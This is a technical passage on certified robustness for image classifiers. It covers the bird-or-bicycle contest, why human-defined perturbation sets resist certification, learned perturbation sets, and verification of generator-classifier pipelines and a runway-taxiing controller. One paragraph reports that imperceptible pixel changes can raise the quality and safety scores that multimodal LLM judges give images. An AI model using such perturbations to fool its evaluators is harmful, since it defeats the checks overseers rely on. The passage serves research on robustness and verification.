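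These certificates are more useful against a known physical hazard than against an attacker who can choose any image. If a camera's mount can tilt by at most 5 degrees, a certificate for that range covers the hazard, apart from approximations such as the black corners. Certified accuracy is then a lower bound on how often the classifier is right under any such tilt, as long as the scenes resemble the test images. *Certified Causal Defense with Generalizable Robustness* (2024) describes how certified radii shrink, or fall to zero, when the images come from a different domain.

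## The bird-or-bicycle contest and the argument that human-defined sets cannot be certified

If an attacker may use any image, people have to decide what each image shows. In *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, Brown, Carlini and colleagues at Google Brain and OpenAI (2018) proposed a public contest on these terms. The task has only two classes, birds and bicycles, which people can tell apart in almost any picture. Ordinary networks can score perfectly on normal test photographs of them.

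*Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge* (Brown and Olsson, 2018) describes a contest in which defenders submit a classifier that returns "bird", "bicycle" or "abstain". Attackers receive its code and trained weights, and they break the defence if they find one clear picture of either class that the classifier labels as the other. They may photograph birds, render 3D scenes, edit pictures or use an image generator. The first defence to stay unbroken for 90 days would win half of the prize pool, whose size the organizers left open.

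At least three people judge each submitted image. They say whether it contains a bird and whether it contains a bicycle, and they may answer "definitely yes" only if they are confident that no other judge would guess "no". The image counts only if every judge answers "definitely yes" for one class and "definitely no" for the other, so images that show both are excluded. The object must also fill at least half of the image, be complete and unobstructed, and not be a toy or a drawing.

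A classifier that always abstained would never make a mistake, so a defence may abstain on at most 20 per cent of a private set of clean photographs and must label the rest correctly. It may abstain freely on all other images. A defender could therefore try to win with a classifier that answers only when an image closely resembles the clean photographs.

### The warm-up

Before opening the contest, the organizers ran a warm-up with fixed attacks. SPSA makes small changes to an image's pixels, using the classifier's scores to estimate which changes do the most damage. The boundary attack moves along the border between two labels in search of a misclassified image close to the original. A third attack tries a grid of rotations and shifts. The table shows the leaderboard from *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, the contest's code repository. The figures are accuracies at 80 per cent coverage,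 so a classifier could leave a fifth of the images unanswered.

| Classifier | Clean images | Common corruptions | Rotations and shifts | SPSA | Boundary attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qin and Uesato, December 2019 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Zhang and Li, January 2019 | 100% | 100% | 99.5% | 100% | 95.0% |
| Baseline trained on ImageNet | 100% | 99.2% | 92.2% | 1.6% | 4.0% |
| Baseline trained on birds and bicycles | 98.8% | 74.6% | 49.5% | 2.5% | 8.0% |

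A perfect score against fixed attacks is weak evidence of robustness. Brown and colleagues showed this with their own defence, which stops both pixel attacks completely by adding random noise to the image and rounding the network's scores to 0 or 1. The noise keeps shifting the border that the boundary attack must follow, and the rounding removes the small differences in score that SPSA relies on. An attacker with access to the code could attack the network without the rounding. Judging by its name, Qin and Uesato's entry used adversarial training and no such trick, but only attackers free to adapt to it could have tested it properly.

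The full contest apparently never opened. The repository's front page lists only warm-up scores, with a note that the organizers are verifying the winning entry and preparing to launch the full contest. The repository, *unrestricted-adversarial-examples*, now belongs to the funder Open Philanthropy, and its last recorded change was on 17 September 2020. There is no sign that anyone staked a defence, attacked one for money or won a prize.

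### Putting human labels into a definition

The contest's rules describe a procedure for one image at a time. A definition of the whole set of images has to say what the procedure measures. Song and colleagues assume an oracle o, a function that gives the human label of every image in a set O of images that look realistic to people. The unrestricted adversarial examples for a classifier f are then

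{x in O : o(x) ≠ f(x)}.

The oracle is an idealization, since it always gives the same label for the same image. In the experiments, the majority vote of five paid workers replaced it. On ordinary MNIST digits, this vote matched the official label 99.6 per cent of the time.

Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, give a newer definition that allows for people disagreeing about an image's label. They start from an image x that the classifier f labels correctly. An altered version x′ is an unrestricted adversarial example if the most common human label is the same for x′ as for x, f gives x′ a different label, and people do not notice the alteration. To test the last condition, participants rate images from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real), and the average ratings of altered and real images must differ by no more than 0.2.

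None of the six published attacks tested on 346 people met that condition. The bird-or-bicycle contest would have accepted obviously altered images as long as the object was clear. The newer definition also excludes images made from scratch, such as the generated digits of Song and colleagues, because they have no original. As with the manufactured stop sign, the condition on labels matters more for safety than the condition on appearance.

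### From a specification to a perfect classifier

Let h(x) be the label that people give image x, or "unclear" if they do not agree on one. For a clear image x, the perturbation set that users would ideally want is

S(x) = {x′ : h(x′) = h(x)}.

This set is the same for every clear picture of a bird, so a certificate for one picture would be a certificate for all of them. If the classifier labels even one possible clear picture of a bird "bicycle", none of them can be certified.

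Suppose that f correctly labels one picture of a bird and one of a bicycle, and that someone certifies f on S(x) for each picture. Every clear image belongs to one of these two sets, so the two certificates would prove that f agrees with h on every clear image.

A verifier needs a rule for S to look for such a proof. People can work out h for a single image in seconds, but they cannot go through every possible image, because the number of 224 by 224 pixel colour images with 256 levels per value has more than 362,000 digits. The rule would have to be a formula or a program that determines whether any given grid of pixel values shows a clear bird. But anyone who had that program could use it to label new images, and it would never be wrong on a clear one, so the network f would be redundant, or at best a faster copy of the program.

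In other kinds of software, checking an answer is often easier than finding it. For example, a program can check that a list is sorted by comparing neighbouring items and confirming that none is missing, without being able to sort. Checking an image label is no easier than classifying the image, because a program that could reliably check the label "bird" or "bicycle" could also classify by trying each label in turn.

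Girard-Satabin, Chihani and colleagues (2019) make this argument about pedestrians in *CAMUS*. A manufacturer would like to prove that a car detects every pedestrian in any image, whatever the weather or camera angle. They point out that there is no exact description of what a pedestrian looks like, and that anyone who could extract the number and positions of pedestrians from an image without mistakes would already have solved the original problem. Serrano, Sylla and Warren (2020), in *Generate and Verify Semantically Meaningful Formal Analysis of Neural Network Perception Systems*, call a formal specification of correct pedestrian classification impossible. That claim is too strong, because the argument shows only that an exact specification is at least as hard to obtain as a perfect classifier, which nobody has.

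The argument also has a gap, because a rule can define a set by producing its members instead of testing for them, as T(x, a) does for rotations. If a program could produce every clear picture of a bird and nothing else, a verifier could work with it directly. But classifying a new photograph would require searching for the settings that produce exactly that photograph, which might take far too long. An exact specification could therefore exist without providing a usable classifier. Both groups of researchers define sets by generating their members, using a simulator or a trained image generator as the program. However, confirming that such a program produces every clear picture of a bird would again require h.

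The obstacle to certification is the use of pixels and human labels, not neural networks as such. Girard-Satabin and colleagues contrast image recognition with a collision-avoidance network for unmanned aircraft, whose inputs include the position of an intruding aircraft. Engineers could write the network's safety requirements as inequalities on those inputs, and researchers proved that the network met several of them.

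### Replacing people with a model

The obvious way around the argument is to replace h with a second network m trained on human labels. The specification is then a program, so a verifier could in principle prove that f agrees with m on every image that m labels confidently. But if m confidently labels a clear image of a bird "bicycle", f must make the same mistake to pass verification.

So a user has to know how often m is wrong, and the only way to find out is to compare its answers with people's on a sample of images. Suppose m makes no errors on 10,000 randomly drawn images. If its true error rate were p, the chance of this would be (1 − p)^10,000, which falls to 5 per cent when p is about 0.03 per cent. This gives 95 per cent confidence that the error rate on images from the same source is below about 0.03 per cent. A million such images could still contain about 300 errors. An attacker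 can look for those, or use images from another source, to which the bound does not apply.

If the user had tested f directly on the same 10,000 images and got the same result, the bound would have been the same. The proof that f agrees with m therefore adds nothing to what the user knows about how well f agrees with people, although one well-tested m could serve as the reference for many classifiers. The human labels are also too noisy for this level of precision. If Song and colleagues' labellers differ from the official labels on 0.4 per cent of plain digits, a classifier that always matches the official labels would show about 40 errors in 10,000 checks.

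The warm-up showed that a classifier with high average accuracy can still fail under attack. The baseline trained on ImageNet made no errors on clean photographs at 80 per cent coverage, but it correctly classified only 1.6 per cent of the images altered with SPSA.

Training against small pixel changes does not remove this gap when attackers may use other images. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, took four of the most robust ImageNet classifiers and searched for images on which two of them confidently disagreed. They used an image generator whose input was 128 random numbers and a mixture of two categories, such as "lion" and "race car". A program adjusted this input until one classifier favoured the first category and the other favoured the second. Each run tried at most about 11,000 images, roughly the same number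 as in the random check above. The researchers kept 1,008 images and asked ten people to choose between the two categories for each.

Each of the four classifiers agreed with between 48.6 and 51.3 per cent of people's choices on images aimed at it. These figures are less bad than they sound, because the average has to be 50 per cent. The two classifiers always disagree and people have to choose one of the two categories, so every choice matches exactly one classifier. One of the four could still have matched people nearly always while its opponents failed, but none did. Each classifier agreed with between 64.6 and 72.0 per cent of people's choices on images aimed at the other three, so much of the disagreement came from searching for a particular network's weaknesses. All four also mislabel between 20 and 29 per cent of ordinary ImageNet photographs, so none would have passed the check of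 10,000 images.

A strong vision-language model, which gives written answers to questions about images, would be a much better m. It might label photographs as reliably as a paid worker, and it could check millions of them. With ten million checks and no disagreements, the bound on the average falls to 0.00003 per cent, but this only bounds how often f disagrees with m. If m is wrong about one image in 10,000, its mistakes are by far the larger source of uncertainty.

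These judges also have adversarial examples. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LLM Judges* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2026) found that pixel changes too small for people to notice could considerably raise the scores that models give images for quality and safety. In the tests of Fazlija and colleagues, GPT-4o reliably flagged the altered images from four of the six attacks, while human ratings exposed all six. The strongest models of late 2026 may do better than these results suggest. Even so, a proof of agreement with one of them would be a proof about that model, not about human judgment, and verifiers would first have to handle networks far larger than those in the experiments on rotation and blur. At present such a judge is more useful for finding errors, because it can sort through many candidate images and pass the suspicious ones to people.

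### Smaller and larger sets

Another option is to certify f on a smaller set inside S(x). The certificates for rotation, blur and brightness do this, so they are sound but cover only part of S(x).

The claim that the smaller set lies inside S(x) still depends on human judgment, because no calculation on the pixels determines how far a 6 can turn towards a 9 and still be a clear 6. TSS, for example, certified MNIST digits for rotations within 50 degrees. Someone has to look at rotated digits to decide whether that range is acceptable, and the right limit may be lower for a carelessly written 6 than for a neat one.

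People can do this fairly well for one image and one angle. They can look at 61 versions of the digit, one for each degree from −30 to 30, and the label is unlikely to change and change back within a single degree. Three parameters at 61 steps each give 226,981 versions to inspect. People cannot inspect a norm ball in 784 dimensions this way, which helps explain how a ball around a handwritten 3 could contain a legible 5 without anyone intending it. Having few parameters therefore makes a set easier for people to vouch for and easier for a verifier to search.

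One can also use sets that are too large. Suppose B contains every clear picture of a bird, C contains every clear picture of a bicycle, and the sets also include some images that show neither. If f provably answers "bird" on all of B and "bicycle" on all of C, it correctly classifies every clear image of either object, and the proof doesn't require the exact boundary of either class.

If B and C share even one image, however, no classifier can pass, because that image would need both labels. If they share none, the rule for B is itself a perfect classifier for clear images, since it accepts every clear bird and rejects every clear bicycle. The rule can put unclear images on either side, but separating the clear ones is the task the network was supposed to learn.

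Abstention loosens this requirement. If f may abstain where B and C overlap, a rough rule for each class is enough to prevent mistakes, but f then leaves every clear image in the overlap unlabelled. If B and C both contained all images, f would always abstain, which the contest's limit of 20 per cent excludes. A user must also trust that B contains every clear bird, because a clear bird outside B but inside C could be labelled "bicycle" without violating the specification.

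### Images on which people disagree

So far h has had a definite value for each image, but people disagree about some images, so S has no sharp boundary. Different definitions draw the line in different places. Suppose 90 per cent of people would call an image a clear bird. Three randomly chosen judges would all call it one with probability 0.9³, or 73 per cent, so the contest would reject the image about one time in four. A majority of five would label it a bird 99 per cent of the time, and under the definition of Fazlija and colleagues it is always a bird.

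An attacker could exploit chance in the judging. If half of all judges would confidently call an image a bicycle, three randomly chosen judges would all do so one time in eight, and each team could make ten submissions a day. The contest made such chance agreement less likely by instructing judges to predict what the others would say. A defender could also appeal to a review board, which could call in more judges.

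Setting the disputed images aside and requiring the right label only where everyone agrees makes S smaller, but it does not make certification possible, because there is still no formula for S. Existing classifiers also fail on undisputed images. In the experiment of Reznik and colleagues, each image on which all ten people agreed was misclassified by one of the two robust classifiers, and the errors on these images were again spread about evenly among the four networks. People had to choose between two categories and could not answer "neither", so some of these images would have failed the contest's stricter test.

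Disagreement between people was also too small to explain the results. Two people gave the same answer 81.3 per cent of the time on average. Seventeen other robust classifiers, which were not used to generate the images, agreed with a person 67.3 per cent of the time on average. Among these 17, those with higher accuracy under attack showed no sign of agreeing more with people.

### Robustness without a proof

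A classifier could be right on every clear image even if, as the argument holds, no one could prove it. People's judgments define h, so people already compute it for clear images, and the argument doesn't rule out a network doing the same.

It does not make testing pointless either, because a single image and a few people to look at it are enough to prove that f is wrong, whereas proving that f is right on every clear image requires a rule for h that covers all of them. The contest relied on this difference, so it could have worked without any formula for "bird".

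Testing cannot establish that no errors remain. A test on randomly drawn images only bounds the average error, as in the calculation above. When attackers choose the images, the result depends on how hard they try, so 90 days without a successful attack would be weak evidence if few people had been attacking. Brown and colleagues therefore planned to reserve the other half of the prize pool for attackers and to publish each week's submitted images so that others could learn from them.

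## Perturbation sets learned from example images

Nobody has a formula for how evening light changes a photograph of a room, but anyone can photograph the room at noon and again at dusk. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning Perturbation Sets for Robust Machine Learning*, use such pairs in place of a formula. Each pair consists of an image x and a real altered version x̃. From many pairs they train a generator g, a network that takes x and a list of numbers u, called a code, and returns an altered image. The perturbation set contains everything that g draws from the codes in a ball:

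S(x) = {g(u, x) : ‖u‖ ≤ r}.

A learned perturbation set has the same form as T(x, a) for rotation, except that a trained network g replaces the formula. A verifier can work with g because it is a program. But users have to trust the example pairs and the training, since there is no formula to read.

### From pairs to a ball of codes

The generator is one of three networks in a conditional variational autoencoder. "Conditional" means that all three receive the original image x.

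The encoder takes x and x̃ and represents the alteration as a code, returning a normal distribution, with a mean and a standard deviation, for each number in the code. The decoder, which is the generator g, takes x and a code drawn from these distributions and is trained to reproduce x̃. Since the decoder already has x, the code only has to represent the alteration, such as the density of the fog, and not the content of the picture. The third network, the prior, takes only x and returns normal distributions for the likely codes. Certification uses the prior because there is no altered image to encode at that point.

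Training minimizes, on average over the encoder's codes,

½ · ‖decoder's image − x̃‖² + KL(encoder's curves, prior's curves).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. Without this term, the encoder could scatter the codes too widely for a compact ball to contain them. In practice, Wong and Kolter weight this term to balance it against the other one.

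The code u is measured in standard deviations from the prior's mean. Suppose the code is a single number, the prior has mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5, and the encoder maps a foggy version of x to a mean of 2.5. Then u = (2.5 − 1)/0.5 = 3, so any ball with a radius of at least 3 includes this fog. Wong and Kolter compute this distance for every pair in a held-out validation set and use the largest as the radius r.

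They require the resulting set to have two properties. The "necessary subset" property is that, for a real pair, some code in the ball produces an image within a small error of x̃. Otherwise the set would miss real alterations. The "sufficient likelihood" property is that the model gives x̃ a high probability on average over random codes from the ball, so typical codes have to produce something like the real alteration.

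Their theorems prove both properties, assuming that training has brought the error and the divergence below stated limits. If the squared error averages at most 9 over the encoder's codes, then the ball around the encoder's mean that contains 90 per cent of them must include a code with an error of at most 9/0.9 = 10. Otherwise, the codes in the ball would be enough to push the average above 9. The limit on the divergence then bounds how far this code can be from the prior's mean, and so how large r must be to include it. The second theorem bounds the average error over random codes from the prior, but with a factor that grows exponentially with the divergence, so the bound is probably too loose to use directly.

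The theorems do not prove that training reaches the limits, or that a new image meets them. They also do not bound the error of the worst image in the ball. Wong and Kolter illustrate this with an error that is zero except for a spike of height a on a base of width 2/a². The spike's area is 1/a, so as a grows, the average error tends to zero while the largest error grows without bound. A few codes in the ball could therefore produce images unlike any real alteration.

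### Corruptions and lighting

For CIFAR-10, Wong and Kolter paired images with versions altered by twelve standard corruptions at their highest severity, including fog, snow, motion blur and JPEG compression. The validation pairs gave a radius of 28 for the perturbation set. To certify a classifier, they used randomized smoothing with normal noise added to the code. The generator produces 10,000 randomly corrupted versions of x, the base network labels each one, and the usual smoothing formula converts the vote into a certified radius in code space.

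| Standard deviation of the noise | Correct, unaltered images | Correct, corrupted images | Certified, radius 2.7 | Certified, radius 3.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.84 | 93.8% | 92.5% | 34.7% | 0% |
| 1.22 | 94.0% | 92.6% | 66.1% | 15.3% |
| 3.19 | 86.7% | 84.7% | 86.7% | 39.4% |

The last figure for radius 2.7 may be a misprint, since it equals the accuracy on unaltered images. If it is correct, every correctly classified image got at least 80 per cent of the votes, although fewer than half got the 89 per cent required for radius 3.9.

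A ball of radius 2.7 contains the codes of a quarter of the corrupted images, and a ball of radius 3.9 contains half. The nearest half consists largely of corruptions such as defocus blur and JPEG compression. A radius of 5 still leaves out fog, frost and snow. The method certified nothing at radius 10.2, which covers three quarters of the corrupted images, so it is far from certifying the full ball of radius 28. Its best result is a certified accuracy of 39.4 per cent for the corruptions that are easiest to encode.

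The learned set was more useful for training. Wong and Kolter searched the ball of radius 3.9 for damaging codes, and a network trained against such searches classified 66.1 per cent of images correctly, compared with 37.2 per cent for a network trained directly on the corrupted images and 17.8 per cent for one with ordinary training. The ball includes blends, such as images halfway between fog and defocus blur, that the corrupted training images do not contain.

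The lighting experiments used photographs of about a thousand real scenes, each under 25 lighting conditions. The task was to label every pixel by material, such as fabric or paper. A smoothed network correctly labelled 30.7 per cent of pixels under ordinary changes of light, and 12.4 per cent were certified at a radius of 7.35, which covers half of the lighting changes. The accuracy is low partly because the task is hard; a network trained under one fixed light, without any certificate, reached only 37.2 per cent.

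These certificates are also difficult to use because computing the vote requires the original image x. The vote at a code u counts the labels of g(u + noise, x), but a deployed classifier receives only the finished image g(u, x) and would have to pass it through the generator a second time. As with rotation, two passes may not have the same effect as one. GSmooth accounts for this mismatch, but Wong and Kolter's procedure does not.

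### Verifying the generator and classifier as one network

Deterministic verification avoids the second pass because it proves a property of the base network's own output, f(g(u, x)). Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022) take this approach in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*. (A distribution shift is a systematic difference between the training images and those in use, such as fog.) They attach the classifier to the generator's output and verify the two as a single network. The image x is fixed, so the verifier searches only over the code u.

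The generator makes this harder than verifying a classifier alone. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) notes that earlier verifiers for generative models required piecewise linear networks, such as ReLU networks, and so could not handle state-of-the-art generators. Many generators use the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), an S-shaped curve that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A verifier can enclose the sigmoid between two straight lines, but the enclosure is loose over a range where the curve bends both ways. For z between −2 and 2, one standard pair of parallel lines is 0.34 apart. Splitting the range at 0 allows lines at most 0.05 apart on each half.

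Splitting every sigmoid would multiply the cases to check, so Wu and colleagues split only where the proof needs it, using a technique called counterexample-guided abstraction refinement. The verifier first tries to prove the property with the loose lines. If it finds a possible counterexample, it runs the real network on that code. If the network misclassifies, the property is false. Otherwise, the counterexample came from the loose lines, so the verifier tightens them enough to exclude it and tries again.

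The experiments measured how large a ball of codes each method could certify for classifiers trained in the ordinary way, with shear on MNIST and fog on CIFAR-10. Refinement enlarged the certified ball in every configuration but took moderately more time.

The shear task became a benchmark in the VNN-COMP competition. For each problem, a tool must determine whether the classifier correctly labels every image generated from a given digit and a ball of codes around the prior's mean. In the 2026 results that Ladner and colleagues report, six tools solved all 72 problems, proving the classifier correct on 64 and finding counterexamples for 8.

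These counterexamples are more informative than those in the MetaRoom benchmark because each one is a code from which the generator can produce an image, so a person can check whether the digit is still legible. But shear has a simple formula, so verifying a classifier against it doesn't require a learned set. Now that several tools solve every problem, a benchmark with fog or real lighting changes would test the method better.

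### One direction at a time

The search is much easier if the code can move only along a line. ApproxLine, a verifier by Mirman and colleagues (2021), certifies the images a generator produces as the code moves between two points. The endpoints might be the codes of a face and its mirror image, so the images between them show the head turning.

Let t run from 0 to 1 along the line. If the generator and classifier use only ReLUs and weighted sums, every score is a piecewise linear function of t. For example, a unit that receives 3t − 1 outputs 0 until t = 1/3 and then rises linearly. Once the verifier has found all the kinks, where the slope changes, it only has to check the scores there and at the two ends. If the correct label leads by 2.0 at t = 0, by 0.5 at the only kink and by 1.1 at t = 1, it leads by at least 0.5 everywhere on the line.

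A large network can produce too many pieces to track, so ApproxLine encloses some groups of neighbouring pieces in boxes, which saves computation but loosens the bounds. ApproxLine can also bound the share of the line on which a property holds. If the lead falls linearly from 1 to −0.25, it reaches zero at t = 0.8, so the label is correct on 80 per cent of the line.

GCERT, by Yuan and colleagues (2023), uses directions in the code that correspond to recognizable changes, such as different weather, another artistic style or eyes that open and close. Yuan and colleagues want each direction to change only one feature, and small steps in the code to make small changes in the image. Because only one number varies, even complete verification becomes computationally practical. Other researchers take such directions from text prompts.

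The drawback is a thin perturbation set. Separate proofs for more fog and for closing eyes do not cover a face with closing eyes in fog, which would require a two-dimensional region of codes. If the "fog" direction also darkens the image, the proof covers fog and darkening together, not fog alone.

### Flipping concepts

*Interpretable but Fragile?* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses certificates on generated images to compare ordinary classifiers with concept bottleneck classifiers. The latter first predict attributes that people can name, such as a bird's wing colour, and then derive the label from them. People can inspect these attributes, and some researchers have suggested that the design also makes a classifier more robust.

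Zhang and colleagues use a generator that produces an image from a code alone, with an internal layer where each of 10 to 36 concepts is either present or absent. They smooth the classifiers either by adding Gaussian noise to the code, which gives the usual certified radius, or by flipping each concept at random with some probability, which certifies the prediction against up to a certain number of flips.

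Suppose each concept flips with probability 0.2 and an attacker flips one of them. The share of random images in which that concept has its original value then falls from 80 per cent to 20 per cent. In the worst case, a label with 90 per cent of the votes before the attack had the votes of all the images with the original value and half of those with the flipped value. After the attack, these two groups contribute 20 and 40 per cent, so the label still wins with 60 per cent of the votes. Surviving any one flip requires more than 87.5 per cent of the votes, and surviving any two requires about 97 per cent.

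The concept classifier's bottleneck gave no consistent advantage. On pictures of 200 bird species, with noise of standard deviation 0.1 on the code, the ordinary classifier kept the reference label for 81.7 per cent of images, with an average certified radius of 0.103. The concept classifier kept it for 77.2 per cent, with an average radius of 0.092. With a flip probability of 0.2, the average number of certified flips was 0.009 for the ordinary classifier and 0.002 for the concept classifier, so hardly any bird picture had a certificate for even one flip. On a task with ten easily distinguished categories, both classifiers kept the label for every image under noise on the code, and both withstood about three flips.

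The low figures for birds may not show a weakness, because changing a bird's wing colour can turn it into another species, and the label should then change. Comparing predictions with the reference labels would not expose this, because the labels come from the classifiers themselves. Zhang and colleagues kept only generated images on which the two classifiers agreed, and used the shared answer as the label. Their certificates compare the stability of two classifiers on the same images, and a high score does not mean that people would agree with the label.

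### Alterations the generator does not draw

All these certificates cover only images the generator can produce, whereas users care about the images a camera will record. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that real images outside the generator's range may give different results. The same objection applies to generators that produce an image of a whole scene from its state, such as the position of an aircraft.

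Strictly speaking, almost every real image is outside that range. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, and codes of a few hundred numbers can produce only a low-dimensional set of such images. A real foggy photograph will at best be close to a generated one.

Held-out reconstruction error measures how closely the generator can reproduce an altered image x̃. For each pair not used in training, a program searches the ball for the code whose image best matches x̃. The search may miss the best code, so the measured error can be too high but not too low. Wong and Kolter found an average squared error of about 0.005 per pixel value for CIFAR-10 corruptions and 0.006 for lighting. These results are good evidence that the generator has learned the kinds of alteration in its data.

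A certificate for a generated image does not carry over to the real image it approximates, because the classifier may change its answer between the two. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a mean squared error of 0.005 over an image's 3,072 values corresponds to a Euclidean distance of √(3,072 × 0.005), or about 3.9, and an error ten times smaller still gives a distance of 1.2. Covering the real images would require certifying a pixel ball of that radius around every generated image, but the smoothed CIFAR-10 classifier that Ghiasi and colleagues attacked had an average certified radius of only 0.47 on unaltered images.

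The average error can also be low when some errors are large. The lighting experiment had 30 test scenes, so even if new scenes come from the same source, we can be 95 per cent confident only that at most about 10 per cent of them have a larger error than the worst of the 30. The test errors don't bound the error for alterations from another source. At the highest noise level, Wong and Kolter's smoothed classifier was right on 84.7 per cent of images with the twelve corruptions it was trained on, and on 65.0 per cent of images with three others, including spatter.

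The other reply is to widen the ball. Wong and Kolter prefer a set that is too large to one that is too small, since an attacker could exploit whatever is missing. Their radius of 28 included the encoder's codes for all the corrupted test images, the furthest of which was at 26.6. Widening the ball guards against alterations that are more extreme than usual or that blend several known ones, but it cannot add an alteration that the decoder is unable to produce. If no training pair shows spatter, for example, a larger radius is not guaranteed to produce it.

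A wide ball also includes images that don't belong in the perturbation set. At the full radius in the lighting experiment, the most damaging codes cast dark shadows that began to hide the objects, so a certificate would require the classifier to keep the original label even when the object wasn't visible. A wide ball is harder to certify as well. None of the CIFAR-10 certificates reaches a radius of 10.2, so widening the ball from 10.2 to 28 adds images to the specification that no certificate covers.

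A user can check how well the certified ball covers real perturbations by collecting new image pairs where the classifier will be used and encoding them. If the codes of 1,000 independent pairs all fall inside the ball, the user can be 95 per cent confident that at most 0.3 per cent of future pairs from that place will fall outside it. Each real image must also be close enough to its nearest generated image for the classifier to treat them alike. Neither measurement gives a guarantee against an attacker who can choose the lighting.

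## Specifying the scene instead of the image: simulators and image generators

The learned perturbation sets in the previous section each start from one photograph. Another approach starts instead from a few numbers that describe a scene, called its state, such as a car's distance from a lane marking. A program draws the scene from these numbers, and the network has to work out the distance from the picture. Nobody needs to label the picture, because the distance was one of the program's inputs.

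Write s for the state, y(s) for the right answer, g for the drawing program, and z for a code that sets whatever the state leaves open, such as wear on the marking. The property to prove is

|f(g(s, z)) − y(s)| ≤ ε for every state s in a stated range and every permitted code z.

The tolerance ε might be 25 centimetres. For a classifier, the condition would be f(g(s, z)) = y(s). Unlike a certificate for rotation, this property requires the prediction to be correct, not just constant, though only on images that g generates.

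### The simulator as part of the property

CAMUS, the framework of Girard-Satabin and colleagues, applies this idea to self-driving cars. Manufacturers already test cars in simulators, but each test covers one scene. In a fatal crash the researchers cite, the car's camera failed to distinguish a white truck from a bright sky, a combination few test designers would think of. A proof over the simulator's whole parameter range would cover every combination it can draw.

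CAMUS divides the software into perception and reasoning. Perception p must recover the state s from the image g(s), so that ‖s − p(g(s))‖ ≤ ε, or at least recover the parts of the state that matter, such as the number and positions of pedestrians. Reasoning then chooses an action from the recovered state. Engineers could verify perception once and repeat only the smaller proof about reasoning for each country's traffic rules. Training both parts together often works better, but Girard-Satabin and colleagues separate them to get properties they can state.

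The main obstacle is expressing the simulator g as logical formulae, which the solver requires, because a realistic simulator may have thousands or millions of parameters. The tool that comes with CAMUS translates neural networks, but not simulators, into formulae. In the demonstration, a short script draws obstacles one pixel wide, and the network must output "change direction" if any of them lies in the bottom half of the image. That rule is a simple condition on pixels, so the example hardly tests the idea of specifying the scene instead of the image. The 2019 paper leaves the results of the proof to a later version.

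### Drawing the road with a small network

Serrano and colleagues avoid translating a simulator by training a small network to imitate one. They collected 10,000 road views from a driving simulator, reduced each to 16 by 16 black-and-white pixels, and recorded the car's distance from the lane marking and its yaw. They trained a decoder to generate the view from these two numbers, and a second network to estimate the distance from the view. They then joined the two into one network, whose output should be within 25 centimetres of the distance it was given.

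The test covered distances from 0.37 to 3 metres to the left of the marking and yaws from about −2 to 10 degrees. Serrano and colleagues divided this region into 400 cells, each about 13 centimetres by 0.6 degrees, and ran a solver on each. The solver proved the property for 218 cells, found counterexamples in 56 and reached no answer for 126. The runs took 208 hours in total.

Each counterexample is a distance and a yaw angle, so an engineer can see where the network fails without looking at images. The errors occurred close to the marking at negative yaws and near 3 metres at positive yaws. More training images from those positions might correct these errors.

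A second experiment added a code z for a gap of varying width in the marking. For distances between 0.75 and 1 metre and a tolerance of 50 centimetres, the solver proved that the network met the requirement in 89 of 242 cells and found counterexamples in 88. The requirement was very lenient, since a network that always output 0.875 metres would have met it in every cell. The errors therefore point to a real weakness in the network or to incorrectly drawn images.

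A trained decoder can produce faulty images because its output may not match its inputs. If changing z also shifts the viewpoint, the distance in the image differs from the distance given to the decoder, and y(s) is wrong. Serrano and colleagues had to restrict the size of one of the training networks to keep the viewpoint fixed while z varied.

### Keeping an aircraft on the runway

A single wrong estimate may do no harm if the vehicle can correct it a moment later. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, therefore verify the path of a vehicle and not just its individual estimates. Their example is a small aircraft taxiing at 5 metres per second, with a camera on its right wing. The state consists of p, the distance from the runway's centreline in metres, and θ, the angle between the aircraft's heading and the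 centreline. A network estimates both from the image, and a fixed rule turns the estimates into a steering angle in degrees:

φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ.

In each time step Δt, the state then changes as follows, where v is the speed and L = 5 metres is the distance between the front and back wheels:

p ← p + vΔt · sin θ

θ ← θ + (v/L)Δt · tan φ.

For example, if the aircraft is 5 metres to one side and pointing straight ahead, correct estimates give φ = −3.7 degrees. Since v/L is 1 per second, the aircraft turns back towards the centreline at about 3.7 degrees per second.

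Katz and colleagues used a flight simulator to render 10,000 training images along 200 metres of one runway, with p between −11 and 11 metres and θ between −30 and 30 degrees, and reduced each to 8 by 16 greyscale pixels. They then trained a conditional generative adversarial network on these images. Its generator produces an image from the state and two code numbers, which represent variations such as whether a dash of the centreline is in view. A discriminator learns to distinguish generated images from training images, and the generator learns to produce images that the discriminator classifies as training images.

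That generator was too complicated for most verifiers, so the researchers trained a simpler ReLU network to imitate it. They also narrowed the range of the code numbers from [−1, 1] to [−0.8, 0.8], because values near −1 and 1 often produced visibly flawed images. The generator and controller together have four inputs, while the controller alone takes 128 pixels as input.

The verification divides the states into 128 by 128 cells, each about 17 centimetres by 0.47 degrees. For each cell, a verifier bounds the steering angle over all states in the cell and all permitted codes. The equations of motion then give a rectangle of possible next states, and every cell this rectangle touches counts as reachable. Suppose θ in a cell runs from 0 to 0.47 degrees and the steering angle from −4.5 to −3 degrees. After one second, θ is between 0 − 4.5 = −4.5 and 0.47 − 3 = −2.53 degrees, a range that touches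 five rows of cells.

To check that the aircraft stays on the runway, the program marks all cells more than 10 metres from the centreline as unsafe. It then marks every cell from which the aircraft could reach a marked cell, and repeats this until nothing changes. The controller is guaranteed to keep the aircraft on the runway if it starts in an unmarked cell. The unmarked cells include every starting position across the runway if the heading error is reasonably small.

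The marked cells on the runway are near its edges, with the aircraft pointing outwards. The results for these cells are inconclusive, and Katz and colleagues report no counterexamples. But in some of them, the aircraft would leave the runway even if the network made no errors. If it starts 1 metre from the edge and points 30 degrees outwards, it crosses the edge in about half a second. Even with perfect estimates, the steering rule turns it by only about 10 degrees in that time.

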